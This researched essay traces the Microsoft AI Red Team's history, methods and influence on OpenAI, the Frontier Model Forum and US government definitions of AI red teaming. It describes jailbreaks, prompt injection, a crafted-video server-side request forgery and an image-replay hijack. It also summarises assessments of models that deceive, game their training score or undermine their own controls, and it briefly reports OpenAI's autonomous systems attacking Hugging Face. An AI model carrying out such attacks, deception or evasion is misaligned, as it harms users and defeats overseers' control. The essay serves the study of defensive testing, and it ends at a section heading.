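# The Microsoft AI Red Team's influence on AI red teaming in industry and government

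## What is AI red teaming, and what is Microsoft's approach to it?

AI red teaming means probing an AI system as an attacker or a careless user might, to find its failures before it is released or misused. The large AI developers now do this routinely, governments recommend it, and specialist firms sell it. Microsoft started early, and since 2018 has had a group, the Microsoft AI Red Team, that attacks the company's own AI models and products. It is harder to say how much of what others do today comes from that group, and the answer depends on what red teaming was before AI and what Microsoft changed about it.

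### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming began as a military practice in which some of a side's own people played the enemy to find where its defences failed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the colour to the Soviets instead of the Prussians.

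Computer security specialists adopted the idea. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s hired specialists known as "tiger teams" did much the same for other organisations. A security red team goes beyond automated scanning by imitating a particular kind of adversary. It picks a goal, such as stealing customer records, and takes whatever route works, including a phishing email or an unlocked door.

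AI systems need more repeated testing than conventional software. A conventional exploit, run twice against the same software, usually gives the same result. A generative model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails now may succeed on the next try. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security-testing company, says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the same attack might work once, 10 times or 90 times in 100 tries. If each try succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A tester who stops after 10 tries will probably miss a failure that will occur once the product has a million users.

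Harm can also occur without an attacker. CSO Online cites Air Canada, whose customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible.

Flaws in AI systems can also be harder to repair than ordinary security holes, which a programmer can often close by changing a few lines of code. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an image classifier) for over a decade and made little progress in stopping them. They add that conventional computing has permanent flaws too, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry responds to these by blocking known exploits and making others harder to carry out.

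From this they conclude that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of security red teaming and should use its tools and rules. Others think AI is different enough to need its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that treating AI red teaming as security work would hold back a young field. The case for merging the two rests on the good observation that attackers do not care whether the weak point is the model or the software around it. In practice the two fields have overlapped little. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the security teams attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported the preparation and scanning that normally begin a security exercise.

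Practitioners also disagree about what AI red teaming is, so two organisations can both say they do it and mean quite different work. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the term an official definition, but a year later, after the hacker conference DEF CON, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) still found open questions about how to do it. Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in a finished model, whereas the older practice challenged plans and assumptions before anyone built anything.

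### The team and its restart

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a Microsoft specialist in machine learning and security, founded the AI Red Team and still leads it. He dates its founding to 2018 in *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, an April 2025 SC Media column, and Microsoft's publications give the same year. CSO Online reports 2019. The 2018 date has better support, although all of that support comes from Microsoft.

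A one-year difference matters mainly because Siva Kumar claims his group was first, calling it "the industry's first red team focused on AI". In a January 2025 post, Microsoft made the weaker claim that the team was "one of the first" in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI, the company's term for fairness, safety and similar concerns. The weaker claim is easier to accept, since Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) dates such teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google from 2019 onward.

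The team's early work was in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems, such as deceptive inputs or poisoned training data. Tech Brew describes an exercise in which team member Amanda Minnich had to break into a Microsoft partner's machine learning system, given only one block of code. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then with several. She gained control by replaying a sequence of images in a loop, like a burglar playing old footage over a security camera's feed.

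Other people at Microsoft did similar work under similar names. In 2021 Will Pearce introduced himself on The CyberWire's podcast *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit* as red team lead for the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. Microsoft has also described an "AI Security Red Team" inside its threat intelligence division. So an old reference to Microsoft's AI red team may not mean Siva Kumar's group as it exists now.

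The team got access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. "The tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," Siva Kumar told CSO Online. Attacks that had worked on earlier machine learning systems did not work on GPT-4, and the team had to rebuild its tools, revise its list of failure types and rethink who counted as an attacker.

Half of the new approach came from Microsoft's AI ethics group, Aether, where Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who asked whether generative models could hurt people, through malice or through flaws their developers had overlooked. According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the two efforts joined forces and brought in a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. The team now also has a psychologist and an expert on bioweapons, and its members speak 17 languages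 between them. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft's conventional security red team remains a separate organisation.

### Whole systems, two kinds of harm, two kinds of user

In August 2023, Microsoft described its AI red teaming practice for security professionals outside the company. Much of the description concerns what to test. Microsoft's AI Red Team tests both models and systems, where a model is the trained network alone and a system is the model together with the data, software, filters and tools around it. Testing a base model such as GPT-4 shows early on what the model can do and how people might misuse it. Testing a finished application can reveal failures that the model alone would never show. When the team tested Bing Chat, it included the whole search product.

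Before chatbots became widespread, Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) warned against relying too much on academic attacks on models and asked organisations to secure the whole life of a system, including its supply chain. This focus on whole systems has had less influence elsewhere than the rest of Microsoft's approach, if Majumdar and colleagues are right that the field still looked mostly at models in 2025.

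The team also looks for security failures and harmful behaviour in the same exercise. Security failures include theft of the model and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Harmful behaviour includes stereotyping and the glorification of violence. Combining them is practical because the same technique can cause both. Most people associate a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, with offensive text. Siva Kumar reports in SC Media that attackers also use jailbreaks to make a system delete database tables. He concedes that the industry knows much better how to handle a security flaw than a psychological harm.

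Finally, the testers act as ordinary users as well as attackers. For the new Bing, they tried to subvert the product and also checked whether it would produce harmful content during normal use. The team describes a third type of user, between these two, as "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with no technical skill and plenty of time. Such curious amateurs, rather than elite hackers, found many of the best-known jailbreaks.

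An attack prompt that fails once may work on a later try, so Microsoft recommends several rounds of attack within one operation, followed by automated measurement of how common each failure is. It expects no single fix to be enough. Output filters, better system prompts and limits on how far a conversation can drift each prevent only some failures.

### The hundred-product paper

The fullest account of the method is a white paper that Microsoft released in January 2025, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. At its centre is a threat model, a template into which the team fits every finding. It has five parts:

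- The system is whatever the team is testing, from a bare model to a finished product.
- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures (a standard security phrase) describe the attack. Tactics are its broad stages, techniques are the methods used at each stage, and procedures are the exact steps that someone else would need to repeat it.
- The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack succeed.
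- The impact is the harm that follows, such as stolen access or dangerous advice.

Most of this is ordinary security vocabulary. The change is in the actor, who need not mean any harm.

One of the security cases concerns an application that used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of a common video-handling component. The testers found that a hostile user could upload a specially built video file that made the server send requests to places outsiders cannot reach, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. This could have given the attacker access to internal resources and greater privileges inside the system. The remedy was to update the component and run it in isolation from the network. The attack did not involve the AI model, so a tester who examined only the model would have missed it.

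The same template also fits a safety case that involves hardly any attack. The system was a chatbot and the actor was a person in distress. Testers played people who were grieving or asking for mental health help, and watched how the chatbot answered over several turns. The weakness, if there was one, was in the model's safety training, and the impact would be on the user's wellbeing. A software scanner would not flag a harmful answer as an error. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that such tests need people experienced at simulating how real people act. Otherwise, a system that deepens someone's distress or gives bad medical advice may reach the public.

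The white paper draws eight lessons from the work:

1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it. The team starts from the harm that could follow and works back to the attack. Capability cuts both ways here: Siva Kumar reports that larger models are easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions better.
2. Breaking an AI system does not take advanced mathematics. Academics use calculus to compute strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards. When the team searched jailbreak forums, it found none of these strings and a great many tricks in plain language.
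3. Red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark scores known harms on a fixed set of questions, and a red team looks for harms that nobody has listed yet.
4. Automation covers more ground. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool, for this purpose.
5. People remain essential. Judging whether a recipe for a toxin would work takes an expert, and judging an insult takes someone who knows the language. Even a team with 17 languages falls short, as Microsoft conceded in July 2026 in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, when it sought outside specialists.
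6. Harms to people are pervasive and hard to measure. Microsoft's own researchers have since found that commonly used red teaming metrics can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.
7. Language models make old security risks worse and add new ones, such as prompt injection.
8. The work never ends. No system is beyond breaking, so a realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it gains.

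All this is good evidence of how the team works, but much weaker evidence that its approach works better than others, because the team chose its own cases and did not compare its results with those of a rival method. The video case also qualifies the account of the restart. GPT-4 broke the team's tools for attacking models, but the problem in the video case was an outdated component, which any security tester would have recognised as a problem long before GPT-4.

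### Telling influence from coincidence

Influence is documented when a later text or practice cites Microsoft's work, names Microsoft as a contributor or uses its tools. It is plausible when shared people, similar wording or timing suggest borrowing but no document shows it. A claim of independent development also needs evidence, such as an earlier date or a clearly different method. A missing citation is not enough, because people often borrow without citing the source.

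Microsoft's early start in AI red teaming is weak evidence that it influenced other companies. Google had its own programme by 2022, and Tech Brew's description of it does not suggest that Google copied Microsoft. Google's testers started with a product's intended users and with fairness, asking for instance whether an image classifier worked equally well across skin tones, while Microsoft's started with security. Both companies had taken the term "red teaming" from the security industry but applied it differently.

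Resemblance is also weak evidence of influence, since people who face the same problem often reach the same answer. Sherrets tells HackerOne's clients to "red team the entire car", not just the engine, which is close to what Siva Kumar was saying about whole systems in 2022. Sherrets may have got the idea from Microsoft, but anyone who had spent time testing networks could have worked it out alone, so without a document the link is only plausible. A citation shows that someone knew of Microsoft's work, but it takes further evidence to show that they tested anything differently as a result.

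## What did OpenAI and other AI developers take from Microsoft?

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have learned red teaming from Microsoft. The two companies have worked together since 2019, and Microsoft's specialists were attacking GPT-4 months before its release. Both companies described their tests in *What is Red Teaming?*, an October 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that year with Anthropic and Google.

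### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI moved first, and in August 2022 began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4. It eventually recruited 41, mostly specialists in fields such as fairness, disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. It chose the fields partly because of problems with earlier models and partly because users were showing more interest in them. The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards, and OpenAI ran further rounds as it added protections. Recruitment could be informal. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an early user of the model recalls getting onto the red team by asking OpenAI whether there was a safety review to join.

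Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 of its specialists in law, policy, research, engineering, security and responsible AI probed the raw model, without Microsoft's safeguards, for as many kinds of failure as they could find. They also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about the dangers in their field.

A second round began while Microsoft was developing Bing Chat. More than 50 specialists attacked the application with its safeguards in place. In weekly sprints, they tested the most important features and risks, wrote up the results and worked with the colleagues responsible for measuring and reducing those risks. They started from the list of risks already found in the raw model, and still found new ones.

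Microsoft's GPT-4 exercise cannot have given OpenAI the idea of recruiting outside red teamers, because OpenAI had started doing so two months before Microsoft knew about the model. Microsoft may have influenced OpenAI earlier, since their partnership was already three years old, but neither company reports this in the brief. The brief also contains no report from either company that OpenAI changed GPT-4, or how it tested the model, because of something Microsoft found.

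In an October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that work on Bing Chat began with "extensive red teaming in collaboration with OpenAI" at the model level. Something useful probably passed between the two groups of testers, but Microsoft did not explain who learned what from whom.

The Microsoft AI Red Team deserves only part of the credit. The Forum's brief credits specialists from across the company and does not name the team. The team worked on Bing Chat, but as one participant in a larger effort. In October 2023, Microsoft was still setting up processes to make sure that the team tested every generative AI product the company classed as high risk. Lokmat Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that only a few Microsoft teams could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models. Many of Microsoft's testers therefore probably tested GPT-4 without seeing either,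 much as OpenAI's recruits did.

OpenAI had been using outside experts in red teaming for more than a year when Microsoft told the UK government that it was building the capacity to have independent experts red team any highly capable foundation model it might train itself, on topics including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Microsoft presented this plan as part of the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July, so it may not have copied OpenAI.

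### Bing Chat meets the public

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users in February 2023, and within days they were getting erratic replies in long conversations. The company limited chats to five turns each and, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, users to 50 messages a day. Microsoft later said it limited chat length to reduce "conversational drift", in which a model's behaviour worsens as a conversation goes on.

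This was an embarrassing result for a product that more than 50 specialists had been attacking every week. The testers may have held too few long conversations, which would be a fault in the method. Or Microsoft may have known about the problem and launched anyway, in which case the red teaming worked and the company made poor use of it. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot on the public in India in November 2022 and that users there had already run into similar trouble, though this doesn't prove that the red teamers knew.

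IBTimes UK also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching Bing Chat unfinished. If so, OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was learning safety practice from Microsoft. But the outlet got a basic fact wrong by linking Bing Chat to GPT-3.5. The Forum's brief identifies it as the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4.

In the brief, Microsoft repeated its advice to test both models and finished products. It added that the weekly sprints could not replace measurement at scale. The failures that testers found by hand served as seeds for much larger sets of test questions. Bing Chat's first week strongly supports the point about scale, because the public can have more long and strange conversations in a few days than fifty testers can have in months.

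### The joint safety board

Microsoft influenced OpenAI's practice most clearly through the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies set up in 2021 to review powerful models. They agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that crossed one before it was first released or used in a further product. According to Microsoft, staff prepared detailed documentation for each review on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including any adversarial testing or outside evaluation. They based this documentation on Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each finished product.

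A Microsoft document helped determine what OpenAI's staff had to show before a release, and GPT-4 went through the process. This documented influence came from Microsoft's responsible AI rules, however, and Microsoft describes the board separately from the AI Red Team.

The board was also easier to bypass than Microsoft's description suggests. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it after the article appeared. Microsoft did not necessarily confirm that it lacked the board's clearance. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was one of the warning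 signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in 2023.

OpenAI's side had lapses as well. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition heard in court in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, probably the same joint board. Murati was under oath, whereas Hagey relied on insiders' accounts of a bitter dispute. Still, all the accounts describe senior people treating the review as optional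 when it got in the way.

### OpenAI's outside testers

The AI Red Team has continued to test OpenAI's models. CyberScoop reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft announced that the team had found it to have "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model". An outside tester who had scanned the model told CyberScoop that the result was "terrible", on a par with some open-source models or worse. Both may be right, because the Microsoft team was comparing GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier models, while the tester was comparing it with a wider range of models. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, which is a reason to treat its praise with some caution.

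OpenAI relies on a growing number of independent groups to test its models. It has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of long autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as the organisations that had tested its o3 model before release. It did not list Microsoft, but it may not have considered such a close partner external.

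The pattern continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, describes targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI also ran external red teaming campaigns against them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, released that July, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

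One of these relationships, between METR and OpenAI, left a public record of what METR changed. That kind of record is missing for Microsoft and GPT-4. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models and made recommendations, and OpenAI then published which ones it had applied and why. The record has limits, since OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft.

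In September 2026 Altman went further, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this promise followed Anthropic's announcement of a similar programme and news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

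On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors. Their work is quite different from Microsoft's attacks on finished products. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of the group's staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its training score instead of doing the task.

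Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

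Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so it could hardly serve as an independent judge of them. The choice of assessors is therefore not a verdict on Microsoft's methods. The programme does show that the pressure for outside scrutiny in 2026 came from a serious incident and a rival's announcement.

### Four methods under one definition

The Forum's 2023 brief is also the best place to look for influence beyond OpenAI, because it describes Microsoft's Bing Chat exercise and OpenAI's expert programme alongside methods from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

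Google DeepMind used one language model to attack another. It was worried that the results of manual testing depend on how inventive the tester is. Its method has three steps:

1. A "red team" model writes questions, and a scoring model picks out those likely to draw a harmful reply.
2. The target, a chatbot version of DeepMind's Gopher model, answers them.
3. The scoring model identifies the answers that are harmful.

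DeepMind's researchers used a language model to write questions that tested for offensive language, leaked data, inappropriate sharing of contact details and bias against groups. Its questions drew offensive replies at least as well as questions that people had written for earlier research. Further training on successful attacks made its questions more effective while keeping them varied. The method is among the field's clearest cases of independent development, because DeepMind published it in early 2022, before Microsoft had seen GPT-4, and it has little in common with having specialists write prompts by hand.

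Anthropic started with national security threats. It asked experts to define the most serious ones, the obstacles that now stop people from carrying them out, and tasks that would show whether a model could help overcome those obstacles. Specialists then probed the model at length. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, taught them to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the public product's monitoring. They found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, and that larger models were more capable. Anthropic warned that such models might make biological misuse easier within two or three years.

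Anthropic and Microsoft differed in what they counted as a finding. Microsoft considered a single bad reply from Bing Chat worth reporting, and could use it as the basis for a larger test. Anthropic considered one alarming answer weak evidence of danger, because someone would need reliable help with many tasks to cause real harm. Anthropic's method is suited to assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe, while Microsoft's is suited to testing a product that millions of people will use.

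Some practices converged. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all brought in subject-matter experts. Microsoft and OpenAI tested in repeated rounds, with and without safeguards. Microsoft and Anthropic both turned what people found by hand into tests they could rerun. In the material reviewed here, none of the companies credits another for these practices, and each is a fairly obvious way to test a model that can talk about anything.

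The Forum's own definition had to cover all four, so it is broad enough that no company has to change what it was already doing. It defines AI red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

The text around the definition resembles Microsoft's approach more closely. The Forum adds that red teaming often covers the full system, including data, infrastructure and applications, and that its results should guide "at-scale measurement", then mitigation, then renewed testing. The phrase "at-scale measurement" also appears twice in Microsoft's case study, but in none of the other three. This suggests that Microsoft's staff helped draft the introduction, or that whoever drafted it had Microsoft's case study to hand. But Microsoft took its own sequence of mapping, measuring and managing risk from the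 US standards institute NIST, so the resemblance shows only that Microsoft's influence is plausible.

The Frontier Model Forum later published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which resembles Microsoft's approach even more closely. It recommends testing systems as well as models, drawing on subject experts, and checking both normal use and deliberate attack. Unlike the 2023 brief, it also advises testers to consider how much a model adds to what a web search already offers, allow for small changes in wording that alter a model's answers, and keep some test questions secret so that they don't leak into training data.

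The Forum calls this publication the first in a series and does not mention its earlier brief on red teaming. It based the advice on interviews and workshops with safety experts across its member companies, but does not attribute any recommendation to a particular company. Microsoft's experts may well have argued in those sessions for testing whole systems, but OpenAI's experts, who had been testing GPT-4 together with its safeguards since 2022, might have done so too.

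## Did Microsoft shape how governments define and use AI red teaming?

Governments document their sources better than companies do. Their reports have footnotes and their guidance often lists contributors, so a reader can look for Microsoft's work there instead of guessing at its influence from similarities. Microsoft appears fairly often, but usually as an authority on attacks or as the maker of a tool, and its ideas about how to run a red team are much harder to find.

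### A warning with a Microsoft footnote

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, published its final report in March 2021. One chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, warned that adversaries could deceive, poison or steal AI systems. "The threat is not hypothetical," the commissioners wrote, because attacks were already affecting commercial machine learning. For this claim they cited a single post on Microsoft's security blog, written in October 2020 by Siva Kumar and a colleague, Ann Johnson.

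The commissioners relied on Siva Kumar twice more. To show how badly prepared organisations were, they cited a survey by him and other Microsoft staff in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. They also urged every government agency to adopt a framework for classifying attacks on AI, and gave as an example the threat matrix Microsoft had built with MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation.

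This influence is documented, and it reached a body whose job was to advise Congress and the president on threats. The evidence was modest, since the sample was only twenty-eight organisations and a company that sells security products has an interest in finding that others lack them. The commissioners took their examples of recorded attacks mainly from case studies attached to the same threat matrix, so these were hardly an independent check.

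The Commission's recommendations on red teams show less evidence of Microsoft's influence. It called for dedicated teams that would try to break AI systems and "make them violate rules for appropriate behavior". Because few people had the skills, it suggested that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies consider building shared groups of red teamers to test many AI projects across the government. It cited a similar proposal for a single independent national red team for AI, from an October 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, and colleagues. The Commission did not cite Microsoft's team, which was by then more than two years old.

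A footnote citing a similar proposal does not show where the Commission got its own. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was one of the commissioners and may well have told the others how Microsoft tested its systems. That makes Microsoft's influence plausible but does not establish it, and Horvitz was not a member of the AI Red Team.

### The White House and the hackers

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies red team their models or systems for misuse, harm to society, and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks.

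At least four of the seven already had red teaming programmes, so the promise could have come from any of them. Its emphasis on biology and cyber attacks is closer to Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts than to Microsoft's weekly attacks on Bing Chat. On this point Microsoft was probably influenced by others, and it cited the same commitments that autumn when it told the UK government about its plans for outside testing.

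A month later, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House supported the event and Microsoft took part, but the organisers were the AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers, and two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI.

The DEF CON event's format was quite unlike Microsoft's. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red teaming exercises, including DEF CON's and the one on Bing Chat. It found that crowdsourced testers had limited time and could reach the models only through a programming interface. They tended to choose harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones might go untested. Specialist teams had more time and explored risks in more detail. The DEF CON event brought red teaming to a large public, but Microsoft had little influence on how it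 worked.

### The president's definition

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Under this definition, testers often work alongside the system's developers and under controlled conditions. The order says that dedicated teams usually do this work, using "adversarial methods" to look for problems such as discriminatory or harmful outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, and ways to misuse the system.

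The Frontier Model Forum had published its own definition of red teaming days before the order. Both definitions use the word "structured", concern systems and cover harmful outputs. The Forum's also covers dangerous capabilities and threats to infrastructure, while the order's adds discrimination and cooperation with developers.

Given the dates, officials probably didn't copy from the published brief, because they must have started drafting such a long order well before it was issued. Someone could still have shared a draft of the brief. All four of the Forum's founders had negotiated with the White House that summer, so each side could have picked up the other's phrases. Even if the order's wording did come from the Forum, Microsoft was one of four companies behind it. Security people have also used the phrase "flaws and vulnerabilities" for decades.

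The order's scope is a slightly better clue to Microsoft's influence. The order defines an AI system as practically any software, hardware or tool that uses AI, and a model as one component. It applies the term "red teaming" to systems, and covers unwanted behaviour as well as misuse. Microsoft had given security professionals a similar description in August 2023. However, Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who mean no harm, while the order refers only to adversarial methods.

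The order's strictest demands, however, were about models, specifically "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had put safeguards around it. Microsoft's team would also test the model with those safeguards in place, because customers use it that way.

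### What outlived the order

The order required the Commerce Department, through NIST, to write guidelines to help developers run red teaming tests. It also required companies building the most powerful models to report their test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

The definition had spread before the order was revoked. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still uses the first sentence of the order's definition word for word. The entry cites NIST's own guide to secure software development for generative AI as its source, so readers may not learn that the wording came from a revoked order.

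*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's updated catalogue of attacks on AI, published a second version of the definition in March 2025, two months after the executive order was revoked. Its glossary credits the order but shortens the definition, keeping unwanted behaviour and misuse while dropping the controlled environment, the cooperating developers and the reference to harmful or discriminatory outputs. It gives no reason for the cuts, which bring the definition a little closer to plain security testing and further from Microsoft's practice of looking for security failures and harmful behaviour together.

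### "Strikingly vague"

The most thorough attack on the definition came from Feffer and colleagues, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, who called red teaming at this level of description "strikingly vague". They listed what the order left open:

- which risks red teaming can catch, and which need some other test
- who should take part besides the developer, and with what resources
- how testers should record, report and manage what they find
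- whether red teaming is enough by itself to show that a system is safe.

They worried that a company could do almost anything, call it red teaming and reassure regulators, which they described as verging on "security theater". The six exercises they compared support this concern. Some had a single round of testing and others had several. Companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the exercises, and Bing Chat was not among them. Anthropic, by contrast, released a full set of 38,961 attacks on an early version of Claude. Microsoft had described its process at some length, but it had published little that an official could use to judge the results or turn the exercise into a standard.

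They proposed a bank of questions for red teamers to answer before, during and after a test. The questions to answer beforehand include which exact version of the model the team is attacking, which safeguards are in place and how much risk is acceptable. Microsoft's threat model template covers some of the same points, but it leaves out what result would count as success and who must fix the problem.

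One answer to the criticism is that a definition only has to establish what a word covers, and the order left the details to NIST. NIST supplied some in its July 2024 profile of generative AI risks, a voluntary guide that divides red teams by membership into the general public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI. The public option looks more like DEF CON than like anything Microsoft's team does. But NIST's guidance for developers on the misuse of foundation models was still a draft when Vassilev and colleagues cited it. Feffer and colleagues were right about the definition when they wrote, and the revocation removed the order's instruction to finish supplying those details.

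### Microsoft in NIST's bibliography

The same NIST catalogue best shows what the institute took from Microsoft, because it has more than 400 references. Vassilev and colleagues cite Siva Kumar's survey of 28 organisations, which the national security commissioners had used four years earlier, as a sign that industry was paying more attention to data poisoning. They list Microsoft's PyRIT and a rival tool, Garak, among open-source software that helps developers find weaknesses in models. They also recommend "spotlighting", a technique from Microsoft researchers that marks untrusted text so that a model is less likely to obey instructions hidden in it.

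For red teaming as a structured process, though, NIST's catalogue cites a paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues and another by Anthropic's Deep Ganguli and colleagues. For expert red teaming, it cites the UK government's AI institute. NIST clearly knew of the Microsoft AI Red Team, since the catalogue credits it by name for PyRIT, but cited other sources for the method. Timing partly explains this, because Microsoft's paper on red teaming a hundred products appeared only two months before the catalogue, while the other three sources dated from 2022 to 2024.

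One of the six authors, Hyrum Anderson, then at Cisco, had worked on machine learning security at Microsoft and wrote a book on the subject with Siva Kumar, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*. Anderson could easily have brought ideas from Microsoft to the document.

One idea does appear in both. The catalogue describes a study, co-written by Anderson, of a commercial system for detecting fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the system had trouble classifying, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods that academics favour. Microsoft's hundred-product paper makes the same point about jailbreaks. But the study first appeared in 2022, more than two years before Microsoft's paper, so if either borrowed the idea, it may have been Microsoft.

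Vassilev and colleagues also take a similar view to Microsoft of what testing can achieve. They say that adversarial testing can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will spend, which is close to Microsoft's advice to make an attack cost more than it gains. Microsoft's team concluded from breaking many systems that no system is unbreakable, while Vassilev and colleagues base their account of testing's limits on theory. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt exists that will make it do so. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

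### CISA wants outsiders and ordinary tests

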